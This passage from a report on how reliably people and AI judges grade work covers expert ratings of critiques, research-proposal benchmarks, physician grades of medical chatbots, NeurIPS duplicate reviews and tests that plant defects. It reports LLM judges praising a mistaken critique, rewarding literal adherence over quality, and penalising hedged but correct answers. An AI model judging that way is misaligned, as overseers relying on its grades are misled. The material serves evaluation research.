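Discussion reduced most large disagreements to 0.3 or less between any two raters, which is still a wide gap on a scale from 0 to 1. Raters found exact scores harder to justify in the middle of the strength scale, where gaps of less than 0.3 occasionally seemed to have no concrete reason. Near the ends, they could usually explain even the difference between 0.01 and 0.1. This suggests that scores on a fine-grained scale are less precise than their decimals imply, except for very good and very bad work.

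Three disagreements stayed large. The first involved the view that poverty doesn't reduce freedom, since only active interference by others can. The critique compares someone born without legs with someone whose government removes them at birth, and argues that the two are equally unfree. Overall scores ran from 0.35 to 0.78, depending on how compelling a rater found the comparison. The second involved a proposal to move households around until every district matches the country's ethnic make-up. The critique replies that people have a right to choose where they live. Scores ran from 0.13 to 0.70 because raters disagreed about whether anyone making the proposal would already have considered such an obvious objection. In the third, raters disagreed about interpretation, and each side continued to find the other's reading implausible.

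Raters also disagreed about how much credit to give vague critiques that pointed towards a good objection without stating it. An expert could easily fill in the rest, so expertise may make such critiques harder to grade. Cooper and colleagues noticed this problem particularly with models, which sometimes made a correct point and then showed in the next sentence that they had not understood it.

### Why focus is hard to score separately

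One critique in LMCA illustrates centrality, the nearest measure of wrong focus. It responds to the position that approval voting, in which people vote for as many candidates as they like, has several advantages, including simplicity, a more diverse field of candidates, and freedom from tactical voting. The critique disputes only the claim about tactical voting. Its example is a voter who likes candidate A slightly more than B and hates C. If C has no chance, the voter should vote only for A, to stop B from winning. Four raters scored the critique.

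| Rater | Centrality | Strength | Strength × centrality | Overall |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Cooper | 0.50 | 0.67 | 0.34 | 0.35 |
| Finnveden | 0.34 | 0.94 | 0.32 | 0.35 |
| Nguyen | 0.50 | 0.55 | 0.28 | 0.27 |
| Oesterheld | 0.33 | 0.63 | 0.21 | 0.29 |

All four raters gave the critique full or nearly full marks for correctness and clarity, and none found any unnecessary material. It would have scored almost perfectly on a rubric limited to those three qualities. Its overall score is only about 0.3 because it leaves most of the case for approval voting intact.

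The overall scores differ by at most 0.08, but the strength scores differ by 0.39. Much of that difference can come from how raters split a single judgement into centrality and strength. One rater may take the target to be the claim about tactical voting and see a strong attack on a secondary point, while another takes it to be approval voting as a whole and sees a weaker attack on the main point. Both can arrive at the same overall score. Cooper and colleagues ran into this ambiguity so often that they stopped trying to resolve disagreements about centrality or strength alone. They score models only on the product of the two, but kept both dimensions in the rubric because the split helped raters think and understand each other's scores.

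A separate grade for focus can therefore be less reliable than an overall grade that includes it. Telling raters the goal in advance would remove some of the ambiguity, because they would no longer have to decide the goal themselves.

Centrality scores can also fail to reflect what many people would call wrong focus. Another position in LMCA claims to derive a moral conclusion from facts alone. It argues that Aunt Dahlia believes Bertie ought to marry Madeline, that all her beliefs are true, and that Bertie therefore ought to marry Madeline. One critique objects that the premise about Aunt Dahlia's belief already contains an "ought". This is wrong, since people can report a belief without endorsing it. A second critique objects to the premise that all her beliefs are true, which does endorse her moral views. Three experts gave both critiques a centrality of 1.00, because both attack the claim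 on which the whole position depends. Picking the wrong premise instead lowered the first critique's strength and correctness scores. Its overall scores were 0.00, 0.00 and 0.05, while the second critique's were 0.95, 1.00 and 1.00.

Cooper and colleagues do not report agreement separately for each dimension, but they print several experts' scores for five critiques. The experts gave identical scores for dead weight and single issue and similar scores for clarity, but differed by up to 0.53 on strength and 0.61 on correctness. The critiques were chosen as examples to discuss, so they can't show how often raters disagree. None contains dead weight, so they also don't show whether experts agree on how much padding a bad critique has.

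### Model scores and the ceiling of 0.85

Claude Opus 4 accepted the mistaken critique about Aunt Dahlia after very little reasoning, praised its precision, and gave it an overall score of 0.9. Cooper and colleagues considered this a fairly typical failure for models in 2025. GPT-5 did best of the models but fell short of the experts. On 209 critiques that both Oesterheld and Cooper had rated, Oesterheld's average distance from Cooper's first ratings was 0.139, and GPT-5's was 0.208. Only a few leading models had a smaller squared error than a judge would get by giving every critique the dataset's average score, just over 0.3.

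Even these results may overstate how well the models judged arguments. The critiques written by models were mostly weak and the researchers' long critiques were almost always strong, so a judge could do fairly well by recognising the style.

*Introducing the Conceptual Reasoning Index* (Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues, 2026) describes a larger version of LMCA with 1,461 critiques of 560 positions. It has 2,140 ratings, so more than half of the critiques must have had only one rater, who in nearly every case was Emery Cooper. According to the research group Epoch AI, a model's score on this version is the correlation between its overall ratings and the experts' average overall ratings, multiplied by 100. Unlike the distances above, a correlation ignores how harsh or lenient a model is overall, so a model that rated every critique 0.1 too high could still score 100.

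Cooper and colleagues estimate that the best possible judge would score about 85, because the experts' ratings are themselves noisy. This human ceiling follows from the definition of reliability. If the ratings have reliability *r*, then

highest expected correlation = √*r*

A ceiling of 0.85 therefore corresponds to a reliability of 0.85² = 0.72, and the other 28% of the variance is noise. The estimate comes from only about 50 critiques, each with four to six raters. It also assumes the noise is unpredictable, but a model that learned Emery Cooper's personal leanings could score above the ceiling without judging arguments any better.

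The Conceptual Reasoning Index gives LMCA a weight of 60%, and ACCoRD and DTBench 20% each. ACCoRD is a set of consistency checks. For example, a model fails a check if it gives "A and B" a higher probability than A alone. DTBench has 407 multiple-choice questions on decision theory. As of August 10, 2026, Claude Opus 5 had the highest index score, 73.6, against an estimated ceiling of about 91. Its LMCA score must have been at least 56, because ACCoRD and DTBench can add at most 40 points to the index. According to Cooper and colleagues, the best LMCA scores were still well below 85 but rising steadily, and would start to level off near the ceiling in about a year. On DTBench, where every question has an answer key, Claude Fable 5 got 98% right.

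### Research proposals and near-chance agreement

TASTE (The AI Safety Taste Evaluation) covers a harder judgement, whether a research project is worth doing. Baig and colleagues started with 93 proposals that researchers had written for Anthropic's Fellows Program, a four-month research fellowship. They had Claude Opus 4.6 work out questions that might have motivated those proposals, and added some questions of their own. The model then wrote new proposals in response. The final set had 135 proposals, three for each of 45 questions.

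Ten AI safety researchers, with six months to four years of experience, graded the proposals from 1 to 5. A 1 meant a typical idea from a language model, a 3 meant the level of a junior researcher on a fellowship, and a 5 meant the level of a full-time AI safety researcher. For each question, four researchers graded the proposals independently and marked their confidence as weak, medium or strong. They then discussed their disagreements in pairs, and each researcher submitted revised scores.

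Baig and colleagues compared each researcher's preference between two proposals with those of the two researchers in the other pair. This test is stricter than the one in LMCA because two people do not seem more reliable when they talk each other into the same mistake.

| Researcher's confidence | Agreement before discussion | Agreement after discussion |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Weak | 56% | 46% |
| Medium | 49% | 42% |
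| Strong | 59% | 68% |
| All judgements | 53% | 49% |

Across all judgements, agreement with the other pair was no higher after discussion than before, and it was close to chance both times. Only the strong-confidence judgements after discussion had agreement clearly above 50%, at 68%. On the kappa scale, this is equivalent to 0.36, compared with 0.06 for the initial 53%.

One explanation is that discussion made the researchers better at recognising which of their judgements would hold up, without improving their judgements overall. Strong-confidence judgements did 10 percentage points better than medium-confidence ones before discussion and 26 points better afterwards. The gain also seems to involve more than pooling two opinions. When Baig and colleagues averaged strong-confidence scores with the partner's pre-discussion scores, agreement was 57%.

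This evidence is thin, though. The 68% rests on about 60 comparisons, so its margin of error is roughly 12 points either way, even if the comparisons were independent. All seven researchers who gave strong-confidence preferences after discussion agreed more with the other pair than they had in their solo judgements. But one of them supplied 30 of the 58 comparisons in that breakdown, while the others supplied at most eight each. That researcher's agreement rose only from 59% to 62%.

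Agreement was probably also lower because the proposals were similar in quality. LLM graders had already removed most of the weaker candidates, and 72% of the researchers' scores were a 2 or a 3. LMCA's critiques, by contrast, range from worthless to decisive. As with the intraclass correlation, judges look less reliable when the outputs are alike, so the difference in agreement between the two studies isn't due only to one judging arguments and the other proposals.

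### Why the researchers disagreed

Baig and colleagues recorded the discussions and had Claude Fable 5 summarise 129 disagreements and sort them by main cause.

| Main cause | Share of disagreements |
| --- | --- |
| Different expectations about the facts, such as how well a technique will generalise | 23% |
| Different weights on importance, tractability and novelty | 21% |
| One researcher misread the proposal | 17% |
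| One researcher did not know of relevant earlier work | 9% |
| Both researchers found the text confusing | 6% |
| Uncertainty about how far the proposal had to answer the question | 5% |
| Other | 19% |

A model produced both the categories and the counts, so the exact shares are uncertain, but the broad division is informative. About a third of the disagreements came from misreading, confusing text or missing knowledge, which more time and better writing could reduce. Another 44% came from different expectations or priorities, which careful reading would not remove.

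Judges who disagree about what matters most will also disagree about whether an output has the right focus, even if they have read it equally well. In one discussion, a researcher defended a proposal to check whether jailbreaks, prompts that get past a model's safeguards, leave detectable traces, because it seemed a simple and necessary first step. The researcher's partner thought it lacked novelty and preferred another proposal. Each understood the other's reasons, but both kept their original rankings.

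### How 135 proposals became 92 pairs

To build a benchmark from such noisy grades, Baig and colleagues kept only the clearest preferences. They included a pair of proposals only if one researcher had scored both with strong confidence after discussion and the scores differed by at least two points. That researcher's preference became the correct answer, or label. Requiring the two-point gap raised agreement from 68% to 83% for proposals written for the same question, though only 18 such comparisons remained. For proposals written for different questions, agreement rose from 64% to 79%.

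These rules left 166 pairs, but one proposal appeared in 40 of them. Baig and colleagues therefore limited each proposal to ten pairs, which reduced the benchmark to 92 pairs from 50 proposals.

Baig and colleagues estimate that human researchers agree with the labels 77% of the time. Most pairs combine proposals written for different questions, and often no outside researcher had graded both. In those cases, the team took a score for each proposal from researchers who had not discussed it with the person behind the label, and checked whether the preferred proposal still scored higher. This method probably understates agreement somewhat, because one score could come from a generous grader and the other from a severe one. The team also gives a more conventional estimate of 83%, based only on the 50 of 92 pairs in which another researcher had scored both proposals.

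The 77% agreement figure also depends on which pairs the researchers removed. When they made part of that choice at random, agreement ranged from 70% to 82%. Excluding the four most frequent proposals left 52 pairs, with agreement of about 70%. So 77% is a reasonable central estimate, but it is uncertain by several percentage points in either direction.

A more serious problem is that filtering keeps the easy cases. The benchmark contains 92 of the 9,045 possible pairs of its 135 proposals, about 1%, each chosen because one researcher saw a clear difference. Expert agreement on ordinary proposals is likely to be nearer 50% than 77%. Even in 16 of the 92 selected pairs, a majority of outside researchers preferred the proposal that the first researcher had judged weaker. One person also supplied 38 of the labels.

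The researchers also had only 90 minutes to grade 15 proposals, or six minutes each, followed by about four minutes of discussion per proposal. The amount of misreading suggests that this was too short. Baig and colleagues also collected preferences between human proposals and proposals from their Opus 4.6 system, without discussion or confidence ratings. Each side won about half the time, and the result was the same when they compared the system with Opus 4.6 working without its extra steps. Agreement between raters was again about 50%, so these ties are weak evidence that the proposals were equally good, since judges who were guessing could also produce ties.

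Spending more time on each proposal might raise agreement, as Emery Cooper's second look did in LMCA. But it probably wouldn't bring agreement close to 100%, because many of the disagreements were about expectations and priorities.

### Models on the same pairs

Baig and colleagues tested 19 models on the 92 pairs. Accuracy ranged from 41% for Gemini 3.1 Pro to 60% for Claude Fable 5, compared with the human estimate of 77%. With so few pairs, each score has a margin of error of about 10 points, so the ranking of the models means very little. Their scores average 52%, with a standard deviation of about 5 points. If all 19 had guessed at random, their scores would average 50% with almost the same spread, and the best would be expected to score about 60%.

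There is still some evidence that Fable 5 was doing more than guessing. Its accuracy rose from 48% to 60% as Baig and colleagues let it reason for longer. On the 74 pairs whose proposals came from different questions, it reached 69% when it could see those questions, an accuracy that random guessing would reach only about once in a thousand tries.

On the 18 pairs whose proposals answered the same question, Fable 5 was right only 31% of the time when it could see the question. The rubric states that all the proposals answer their questions well enough and that judges should concentrate on the quality of the ideas. The models were also given this rubric, but they often judged the proposals by how closely they followed the question. They based 42% of their written justifications for same-question pairs on this, compared with 5% for the other pairs. When Baig and colleagues hid the question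 from five of the models, their average accuracy on the same-question pairs rose by 17 points.

Eighteen pairs is a very small sample, but a judge with this habit would be bad at detecting answers that follow the rules and miss the goal. It would reward an answer for doing what the request literally asked, when its task is to decide whether the result is worth having.

A model can also recognise a quality that experts value and still give it almost no weight in its final grade. Baig and colleagues asked five of the models which proposal in each pair was more important, more tractable or more novel. The models' judgments of novelty matched the researchers' preferences fairly well (correlations of 0.36 to 0.51) but had little connection with the models' own preferences. The models' preferences instead followed their judgments of importance, which were only weakly related to the researchers'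 preferences (correlations of 0.07 to 0.23).

Swapping the order of the two proposals also changed the models' stated probabilities, by an average of 4 to 25 percentage points depending on the model. The models most sensitive to order tended to be less accurate, even though Baig and colleagues averaged the results from both orders.

Noisy labels explain only part of the models' poor results. If they were the main cause, the models should do much better on pairs whose label outside researchers had confirmed. Fable 5 got 64% of those pairs right, and 56% of the pairs where the outside researchers disagreed with the label. Kimi K3, the second-best model, got 57% and 56%. The way Baig and colleagues produced the proposals may also have lowered the models' scores. Opus 4.6 had graded the early drafts and discarded most of them, which would tend to remove the differences in quality that LLM judges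 can detect.

The researchers who matched a filtered set of labels 77% of the time had discussed the proposals first, while the models had no such discussion. Researchers grading alone barely agreed with each other. The result is evidence that the models did worse than researchers after discussion, but it does not show how a researcher working alone would have scored on the 92 pairs.

Baig and colleagues point out that Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6-sol scored near chance on TASTE, at 51% and 48%, even though they were among the best models on general tests of AI agents.

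Models do far better when they are judged by experimental results. In *TasteVal* (Sherburn, 2026), models designed experiments on a fixed research problem, and a separate coding agent ran them. The score depends on how much computing power a model needs to match the best human expert's result. Across eight tasks, Claude Opus 5.5 was about 2.3 times as efficient as the experts (95% interval 1.15 to 4.37).

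Designing experiments for a given problem is a different skill from choosing which problem to work on, so a model could be good at one and poor at the other. The models may also judge proposals better than their TASTE scores suggest, if the labels partly reflect the preferences of ten people. The 77% agreement from outside researchers is only limited evidence against this, because all ten came from the same two AI safety organisations and may share preferences.

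## Records from working grading programmes

The LMCA and TASTE panels had at most ten members. Much larger sets of grades come from organisations that needed them for practical purposes, such as scoring medical chatbots or choosing conference papers. These records show how often qualified judges disagree in ordinary grading.

### Physicians' grades in HealthBench

HealthBench, OpenAI's test of medical chatbots, has 5,000 conversations and criteria written by physicians. *OpenAI's HealthBench in Action* (Ravichandran, Kumar and colleagues, 2025) describes its seven themes, two of which are close to the defects discussed here. Hedging covers whether a reply expresses suitable uncertainty, for example when a user demands the cause of a headache but refuses to give details. Context seeking covers whether the chatbot notices that important information is missing and asks for it.

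Borgohain and Mariathas analysed physicians' grades of chatbot replies against a shared set of 34 criteria. Each case paired one reply with one criterion, and physicians marked the criterion as met or not met. The 186 physicians made 60,896 judgements on 29,511 cases and disagreed on 22.5% of the cases.

The physicians marked the criterion as met 77.0% of the time. Two physicians marking at random at that rate would disagree on 2 × 0.77 × 0.23 = 35% of cases. The real physicians disagreed a little over a third less often than that, which is a kappa of roughly 0.36.

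Disagreement was highest for context seeking, at 30.0%, followed by emergency referrals at 25.8%. The rate for hedging was low, at 19.2%, which may be because overconfidence is fairly easy to grade or because nearly every reply passed, leaving little to disagree about. We can't tell which without the pass rate for each theme.

### Where the variation lies

Borgohain and Mariathas split the variance of the grades much as in generalizability theory. They attribute 2.4% to the physician, 15.8% to the criterion and 81.8% to a residual they call case-level. They interpret the residual as noise, made up of physicians' particular reactions to individual cases and momentary inconsistency.

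Treating the whole residual as noise overstates the noise, because the model has no separate term for the case. The residual therefore also contains real differences between replies that both physicians noticed. The disagreement rate can roughly separate the two. If "met" counts as 1 and "not met" as 0, the variance within a case is half the disagreement rate, or about 0.11. The total variance is 0.18, so about 62% of it lies within cases. Subtracting the 2.4% due to differences in physicians' general leniency leaves about 60% for disagreement over particular cases.

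| Source of variation | Published share | Rough share with the residual split |
| --- | --- | --- |
| How lenient the physician is in general | 2.4% | 2.4% |
| How easy the criterion is to meet | 15.8% | 15.8% |
| Differences between replies that physicians agree on | Part of the 81.8% residual | 22% |
| Disagreement over particular cases | Part of the 81.8% residual | 60% |

By far the largest part of the disagreement is still over particular cases, and Borgohain and Mariathas could explain very little of it. The criterion accounted for only 3.6% to 6.9% of the variation in whether physicians disagreed. Some medical specialties had slightly more disagreement than others, but no two of the 26 differed clearly. Physicians seemed no more consistent within their own specialty, but the researchers had to infer each physician's specialty from the cases that physician graded, so they could have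 missed a real effect.

Statistical models could not reliably predict the disagreements either. Given one disputed and one undisputed case, a model that used features such as the length of the reply and the wording of the criterion identified the disputed one 58% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Models that used numerical representations of the full text did slightly worse than guessing.

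Physicians agreed more about clearly good replies than about borderline ones, partly because of how Borgohain and Mariathas measured quality. They used the share of physicians who passed a reply, so a reply that nearly every physician passed could not have much disagreement. When they left out the grades for the case in question, quality explained about 3% of the variation in disagreement.

### Replacing raters or clarifying cases

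Judging by the variance shares, removing unusually strict or lenient physicians would probably barely increase agreement. The physician part of the variance is 0.0043, so a typical physician's pass rate is about 7 percentage points above or below the average. Making everyone equally lenient would lower disagreement by about 2 × 0.0043, or 0.9 percentage points, from 22.5% to 21.6%. Borgohain and Mariathas tried a weaker version by dropping the votes of seven outlying physicians, and disagreement fell by 0.06 points.

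Leniency matters more when different physicians grade rival chatbots, because a difference of 7 points could easily decide which looks better.

Clarifying cases looks more promising. Physicians had separately labelled the prompts for 8,526 cases by the kind of uncertainty involved.

| Uncertainty in the prompt | Cases | Disagreement |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 2,730 | 13.2% |
| Only genuine medical uncertainty | 2,376 | 13.4% |
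| Missing context or ambiguous phrasing | 3,420 | 28.0% |

The average disagreement rate across these cases is 19.2%. If clarification lowered the rate for unclear cases to 13.2%, the average would fall to 13.3%, removing almost a third of the disagreement. Unclear prompts can account for this share of the total and still explain only about 3% of the variation, because the 3% figure measures how well the label predicts which individual cases will cause disagreement. It predicts them badly because physicians agreed on 72% of the unclear cases.

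However, the estimate is a best case. Nobody rewrote the prompts and had physicians grade the replies again, and unclear prompts may differ from clear ones in other ways, including the criteria physicians applied to them. The average of 19.2% also matches the rate for the hedging theme, so the labels probably cover only that theme. In a second set of labels, covering 3,230 cases, physicians disagreed 35.3% of the time when the prompt lacked context and 25.8% of the time when it had enough.

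More context can also reveal uncertainty that judges had overlooked. *Judgment Sieve* (2023) reports that people rating how closely "bank" and "money" are related became less certain after seeing "bank" used for the side of a river. In a context-seeking test, the prompt leaves out details on purpose because the chatbot is supposed to ask for them. An evaluator could leave the prompt unchanged and tell only the graders which details are missing and which questions a good reply would ask.

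### Advice that physicians have to infer

The HealthBench analysis shows that physicians disagree over particular replies, but it does not show what those replies have in common. *ClinConsensus* (Zheng, Li and colleagues, 2026), a Chinese benchmark, offers a clue. Two separate groups of physicians graded the same replies from 11 models to 250 medical cases. One group had 90 physicians, most of them residents (doctors still in specialist training), and the other had 45 physicians who were more senior. Each case had 30 yes-or-no criteria, which gave 82,500 matched decisions.

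They measured agreement by macro-F1, which averages the agreement on "met" decisions and the agreement on "not met" decisions, each calculated like the positive agreement described earlier. Macro-F1 ranged from 0.706 to 0.837 across the models, with a mean of 0.772. The groups marked 51.0% and 54.3% of criteria as met, so grading at random would give about 0.50. The mean corresponds to disagreement on about 23% of decisions and a kappa of about 0.54. The disagreement rate is almost the same as in HealthBench, but kappa is higher because the grades are more evenly split.

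Agreement was lowest for Kimi K2.5 and Claude Opus 4.6. More than 28% of their replies had a macro-F1 below 0.6, compared with 5% to 7% for the three models with the highest agreement. Zheng and colleagues found that the disputed replies were often medically plausible but left important details implicit, such as when to seek emergency care, medication limits or follow-up plans.

One case involved a patient with diabetes, high blood pressure, chest tightness and near-fainting. Claude Opus 4.6 identified the main risks and gave generally sound advice, but the two groups agreed far less when grading its reply (macro-F1 of 0.253) than when grading Grok 4.1 Fast's (0.921). Many of the disputed criteria required something specific, such as a threshold for emergency care, a warning against changing medication without a doctor, or concrete steps to take at home. Some physicians accepted general advice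 as meeting these criteria and others did not.

A score of 0.253 is far below the 0.50 that random grading would typically give, so occasional slips probably don't explain it. Such a low score is more likely if one group consistently gave credit for implied advice while the other refused it. This could also explain why HealthBench's physicians differed little in general leniency but a lot on individual replies. Two physicians may be equally strict with explicit advice but differ in how much they read into vague advice. Cooper and colleagues' raters had the same difficulty with critiques that only hinted at a good objection.

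If so, vagueness itself would make grades less reliable, because each judge has to fill in what a vague reply leaves out. The evidence is only suggestive, since Zheng and colleagues chose the examples to illustrate low agreement and did not count how many disputed replies were vague.

The differences between models may also be due to the number of graders. In the senior group, 21 to 31 physicians graded each of the four models with the highest agreement, while 4 to 12 graded each of the other seven. With so few graders, one person's unusual standard could affect a large share of a model's grades.

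### Conference papers judged twice

Criteria such as HealthBench's divide a judgement into small parts. Conference reviewers have a task closer to grading outputs that follow the rules but miss the goal, because they must decide whether a paper that breaks no rules is worth accepting. NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference, has twice had separate committees judge the same papers.

In 2014, the conference's programme chairs, Cortes and Lawrence, chose about a tenth of the 1,678 submissions at random. They divided the reviewers randomly into two committees and split the area chairs, who oversee the reviews, by hand to balance their expertise. They later reanalysed the results in *Inconsistency in Conference Peer Review* (2021). *Has the Machine Learning Review Process Become More Arbitrary* (Beygelzimer, Dauphin and colleagues, 2023) describes the larger 2021 version, in which each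 chosen paper had two area chairs and twice the usual number of reviewers. The organisers split these people at random between two copies of the paper.

| | 2014 | 2021 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Papers judged twice | 166 | 882 |
| Conflicting decisions | 43 (25.9%) | 203 (23.0%) |
| Conflicts expected by chance | 37.5% | 35.1% |
| Accepted papers that the other committee rejected | 49.5% | 50.6% |

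The chance figures assume that both committees accept papers at random, at about their actual acceptance rate. Because committees reject most submissions, they would agree on most papers even if they chose at random. The last row of the table is therefore more informative. It means that rerunning the process would replace about half of the accepted papers.

The 2021 conflict rate is slightly too low because it counts 118 withdrawn papers as agreements. Authors withdrew these papers after seeing their first reviews, and no committee decided on them. *The Review Lottery* (Huang, 2026) excludes them, which raises the conflict rate to 26.6% (95% interval 23.6% to 29.8%) and the rate expected by chance to about 39%. Chance-corrected agreement is then about 0.31 in both years, slightly lower than between HealthBench's individual physicians, even though each committee pooled and discussed several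 reviews.

Agreement was worse still on the best papers. In 2021 the two sets of committees picked 29 and 25 papers for special presentation, and only three papers were on both lists. The committees disagreed only 8% less often than they would have by chance. An evaluator who uses grades to pick the best few outputs may therefore get much less reliable results than one who uses them to reject the worst.

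For 50 papers in 2021, authors replied only to the reviewers of the copy with the higher score, which may have widened the gap between the copies and caused some of the conflicts. Area chairs knew which papers were duplicates in 2014 but not in 2021, and reviewers did not know in either year.

### Why the committees conflicted

In 2021, the organisers showed area chairs the other committee's reviews and asked about the conflict. In 48% of the responses, the area chair considered the paper borderline and saw no real disagreement. In another 45%, the area chair stood by their own committee's decision, and in 7% they thought the other committee was right. Some conflicts arose because one committee had found a serious problem that the other had missed, such as an incorrect proof or very similar earlier work. The survey covers only 99 of the 203 papers, and the area chairs who answered may have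 been unusually conscientious.

On 24 papers, the committees reached opposite decisions even though each was unanimous, so not every conflict was over a borderline paper. A judge's colleagues on the same panel are therefore an imperfect check on their decision, especially if they have discussed the case.

The scores from 2014 support the same conclusion. Cortes and Lawrence split the variance of about 6,000 review scores into 1.28 for the paper, 0.24 for the reviewer's general leniency and 1.27 for the reviewer's particular opinion of the paper. Once leniency is removed, the remaining variance comes about equally from quality that reviewers agree on and from personal opinion.

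They considered the even split consistent with the correlation of 0.55 between the two committees' average scores. But the split describes a single reviewer, and each paper had at least three reviewers per committee. By the Spearman-Brown formula, averages of three reviewers should correlate at about 0.75. A correlation of 0.55 implies a single-reviewer reliability of only 0.29. The gap may arise because reviewers on the same committee move closer together during discussion, which the model counts as agreement about the paper's quality. Huang raises this possibility for similar data. In 2021, discussion barely raised the correlation between the two committees' average scores, from 0.575 to 0.586.

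Larger collections of reviews give similar results. *Thousands of scientists find AI rarely says no in science* (2026) draws on reviews of 26,731 submissions to 46 conferences. When one reviewer scored a paper above another, independent reviewers agreed 61.0% of the time. This is higher than the 53% among TASTE's researchers before discussion, but close to chance. Different people reviewed the two papers in each pair, so differences in reviewers' leniency probably lowered the agreement rate.

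### Faults that one judge flags and another misses

When a fault is rare, judges can agree on most outputs but still disagree about which ones have the fault. NeurIPS reviewers could flag a paper for ethical concerns, and in 2021 two sets of committees reviewed the same 882 papers. One set flagged 23 papers and the other flagged 22, but they had only three in common. They gave the same verdict on 95.6% of papers, yet kappa was only 0.11 and positive agreement was 13%. Beygelzimer and colleagues attribute the inconsistency to reviewers being unsure which papers to flag.

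A Japanese adaptation of HealthBench, *JHealthBench-L* (2026), had a similar result. Pairs of reviewers checked grading criteria that another physician had already selected and edited. They agreed 93.7% of the time, but kappa was close to zero. Both reviewers approved the criterion in 93.6% of cases and both found a problem in only about 0.1%. In the other 6%, only one reviewer objected.

If an evaluator passes an output unless both judges object, almost every output that follows the rules but misses the goal will get through. Acting on a single objection catches more of them but also means acting on every false alarm, and the records don't show which objections were right.

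### Two grades cannot explain a disagreement

HealthBench's disagreement rate of 22.5% could arise in two different ways. If every case has a correct grade and each physician independently gets 12.9% of cases wrong, two physicians will disagree on 22.5% of cases (2 × 0.129 × 0.871). The rate will be the same if nobody makes mistakes but 45% of cases are open to two reasonable views and physicians divide evenly between them, because two physicians will then disagree on half of those cases.

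| | Physicians make slips | Cases are open to two views |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Two physicians disagree | 22.5% of cases | 22.5% of cases |
| Ten physicians all agree | 25% of cases | 55% of cases |
| Usual division when ten disagree | 9 to 1 or 8 to 2 | Close to 5 to 5 |

Two physicians may grade a case differently because one of them made a slip or because the case is open to two views. Ten grades per case would easily separate these explanations, but 94.1% of HealthBench cases have exactly two. If physicians make slips, taking the majority of three grades cuts the error rate from 12.9% to about 4.6%. If cases are open to two views, a third grade only shows which view the third physician holds.

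In *Evaluating Large Language Model Raters for German Open-Response Clinical Questions* (2026), ten physicians graded whether models' answers to 200 clinical questions were correct, with an average pairwise kappa of 0.61. Agreement on how difficult the questions were was much lower, with an alpha of 0.21, so a panel that agrees on correctness can still lack a shared standard for a less definite quality. In a larger set of answers, physicians left 2,770 undecided, and one extra grade settled 2,537 of them. Nearly every answer then had a label, but this doesn't show that the outvoted physicians were mistaken.

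Even ten grades would not reveal an error that all ten physicians share. Nobody planted faults in the HealthBench replies or the NeurIPS papers, so we can't count the vague or overconfident work that every judge accepted. The closest thing to an outside check is how often the NeurIPS papers were later cited. Among papers accepted in 2014, Cortes and Lawrence found almost no correlation (0.05) between review scores and citations seven years later. Among the rejected papers they could trace, the correlation was 0.22. The reviewers seem to have been better at recognising weak papers than at predicting which good ones would matter, though accepted papers all had fairly high scores, which tends to weaken any correlation, and citations are a poor measure of quality.

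## Experiments that plant a defect and test whether judges notice

Researchers can plant defects themselves, which gives them a known correct answer to check judges against, something panels and grading records lack. They change only a response's focus, specificity or expressed certainty and see whether the grade changes.

Suppose the clinic manager had received a good answer about the heart failure test. Small edits could give it each defect.

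| Version | Answer |
| --- | --- |
| Original | Hold off for now. The only study covers hospital patients, so the test may miss milder cases. Ask the maker for results from clinics like yours. |
| Wrong focus | Hold off for now. The cartridges need refrigeration, so you may run short of space. Ask the maker for the exact dimensions. |
| Vague | Hold off for now. The evidence has some limits, so results may vary. Ask the maker for more information. |
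| Overconfident | Hold off for now. The only study covers hospital patients, so the test will miss milder cases. Ask the maker for results from clinics like yours. |

A judge who notices the defect should grade the edited version lower. Researchers also need harmless edits, such as replacing "hold off" with "wait", to identify judges whose grades change after any edit. *MAWILE* (2026), an audit of LLM judges, includes both kinds. In one setting, GPT-5.6 Luna changed its verdict 2.3% of the time when it graded the same item again, and 6.0% of the time after an edit that kept the meaning. After edits that made the item worse, its verdict moved in the right direction 62.9% of the time.

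It is hard to add one defect to a text without changing anything else. Researchers usually have a language model write the edits, and *From 'May' to 'Is'* (2026) found that models often shift the certainty of a text when they rewrite it. An edit meant to make an answer vaguer can therefore change its confidence too. Faulty test material can also produce a false finding about LLM judges, as happened in *The Test Oracle Problem in Synthetic LLM-as-Judge Corpora* (2026), where a length limit had cut off one model's texts without warning. Larger samples, a replication and a controlled manipulation each made the false finding look more convincing.

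### Added certainty when judges have the correct answer

*Are LLM-Judges Robust to Expressions of Uncertainty?* (2024) introduced EMBER, a benchmark that includes 2,000 answers to factual questions. GPT-4o added either a phrase of certainty, such as "very confidently", or a hedge, such as "I'm not sure", to each answer without changing the facts. Judges received the question, a reference answer and the model's answer, and marked the model's answer correct or incorrect.

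Nine people graded 100 of these answers, with three people assigned to each version. They were 87.3% accurate on both the plain answers and those with added certainty, and 87.0% accurate on those with added hedges. With only 300 judgements per version, the study could easily have missed a difference of about five percentage points. The hedges may also have made the graders agree with each other less, as their average kappa was 0.79 for plain answers and 0.68 for hedged ones.

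Most of the LLM judges reacted much more strongly. The table gives the share of correct answers from GPT-4 that each judge accepted.

| Judge | Plain | Added certainty | Added hedge |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4o | 92.7% | 91.2% | 73.7% |
| GPT-4-turbo | 86.5% | 86.5% | 88.5% |
| GPT-3.5-turbo | 82.6% | 77.9% | 77.4% |
| Llama-3-70B | 94.8% | 94.4% | 91.8% |
| Llama-3-8B | 95.0% | 90.1% | 47.8% |

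Hedging also raised GPT-4o's accuracy on GPT-4's wrong answers, from 82.1% to 88.6%. GPT-4o had become readier to reject anything hedged, so the gain doesn't reflect better judgement. Some hedges partly withdraw the answer, as in "I cannot provide a definitive answer, but", and a strict judge might reasonably treat that as not answering. But the people who graded hedged answers rarely seem to have done so.

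The penalty was large enough to reverse a ranking. In a separate comparison without an answer key, Llama-3-70B preferred GPT-4o's answers to GPT-3.5-turbo's in 58.6% of cases. After the researchers added hedges to GPT-4o's answers, the figure fell to 22.8%.

### Why tone affected people in another study

The human result in EMBER seems to conflict with Hosking and colleagues' finding that crowdworkers miss more factual errors in assertive answers, but the two tasks were very different. The people in EMBER had a reference answer and only needed to decide whether a short answer matched it. Hosking and colleagues' crowdworkers had to check summaries, product descriptions and how-to guides for any false statement, without a reference answer. That takes much more work, which makes it tempting to trust a confident tone instead of checking.

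Hosking and colleagues' assertive and cautious versions were separate answers, so they also differed in content. The instruction to be cautious raised the share of refusals from 3.5% to 24%, and the researchers left refusals out of their main results. The remaining cautious answers tended to be shorter and to make fewer factual claims. In their own annotations, the researchers found fewer factual errors in these answers than in ordinary ones, but the crowdworkers thought there were more.

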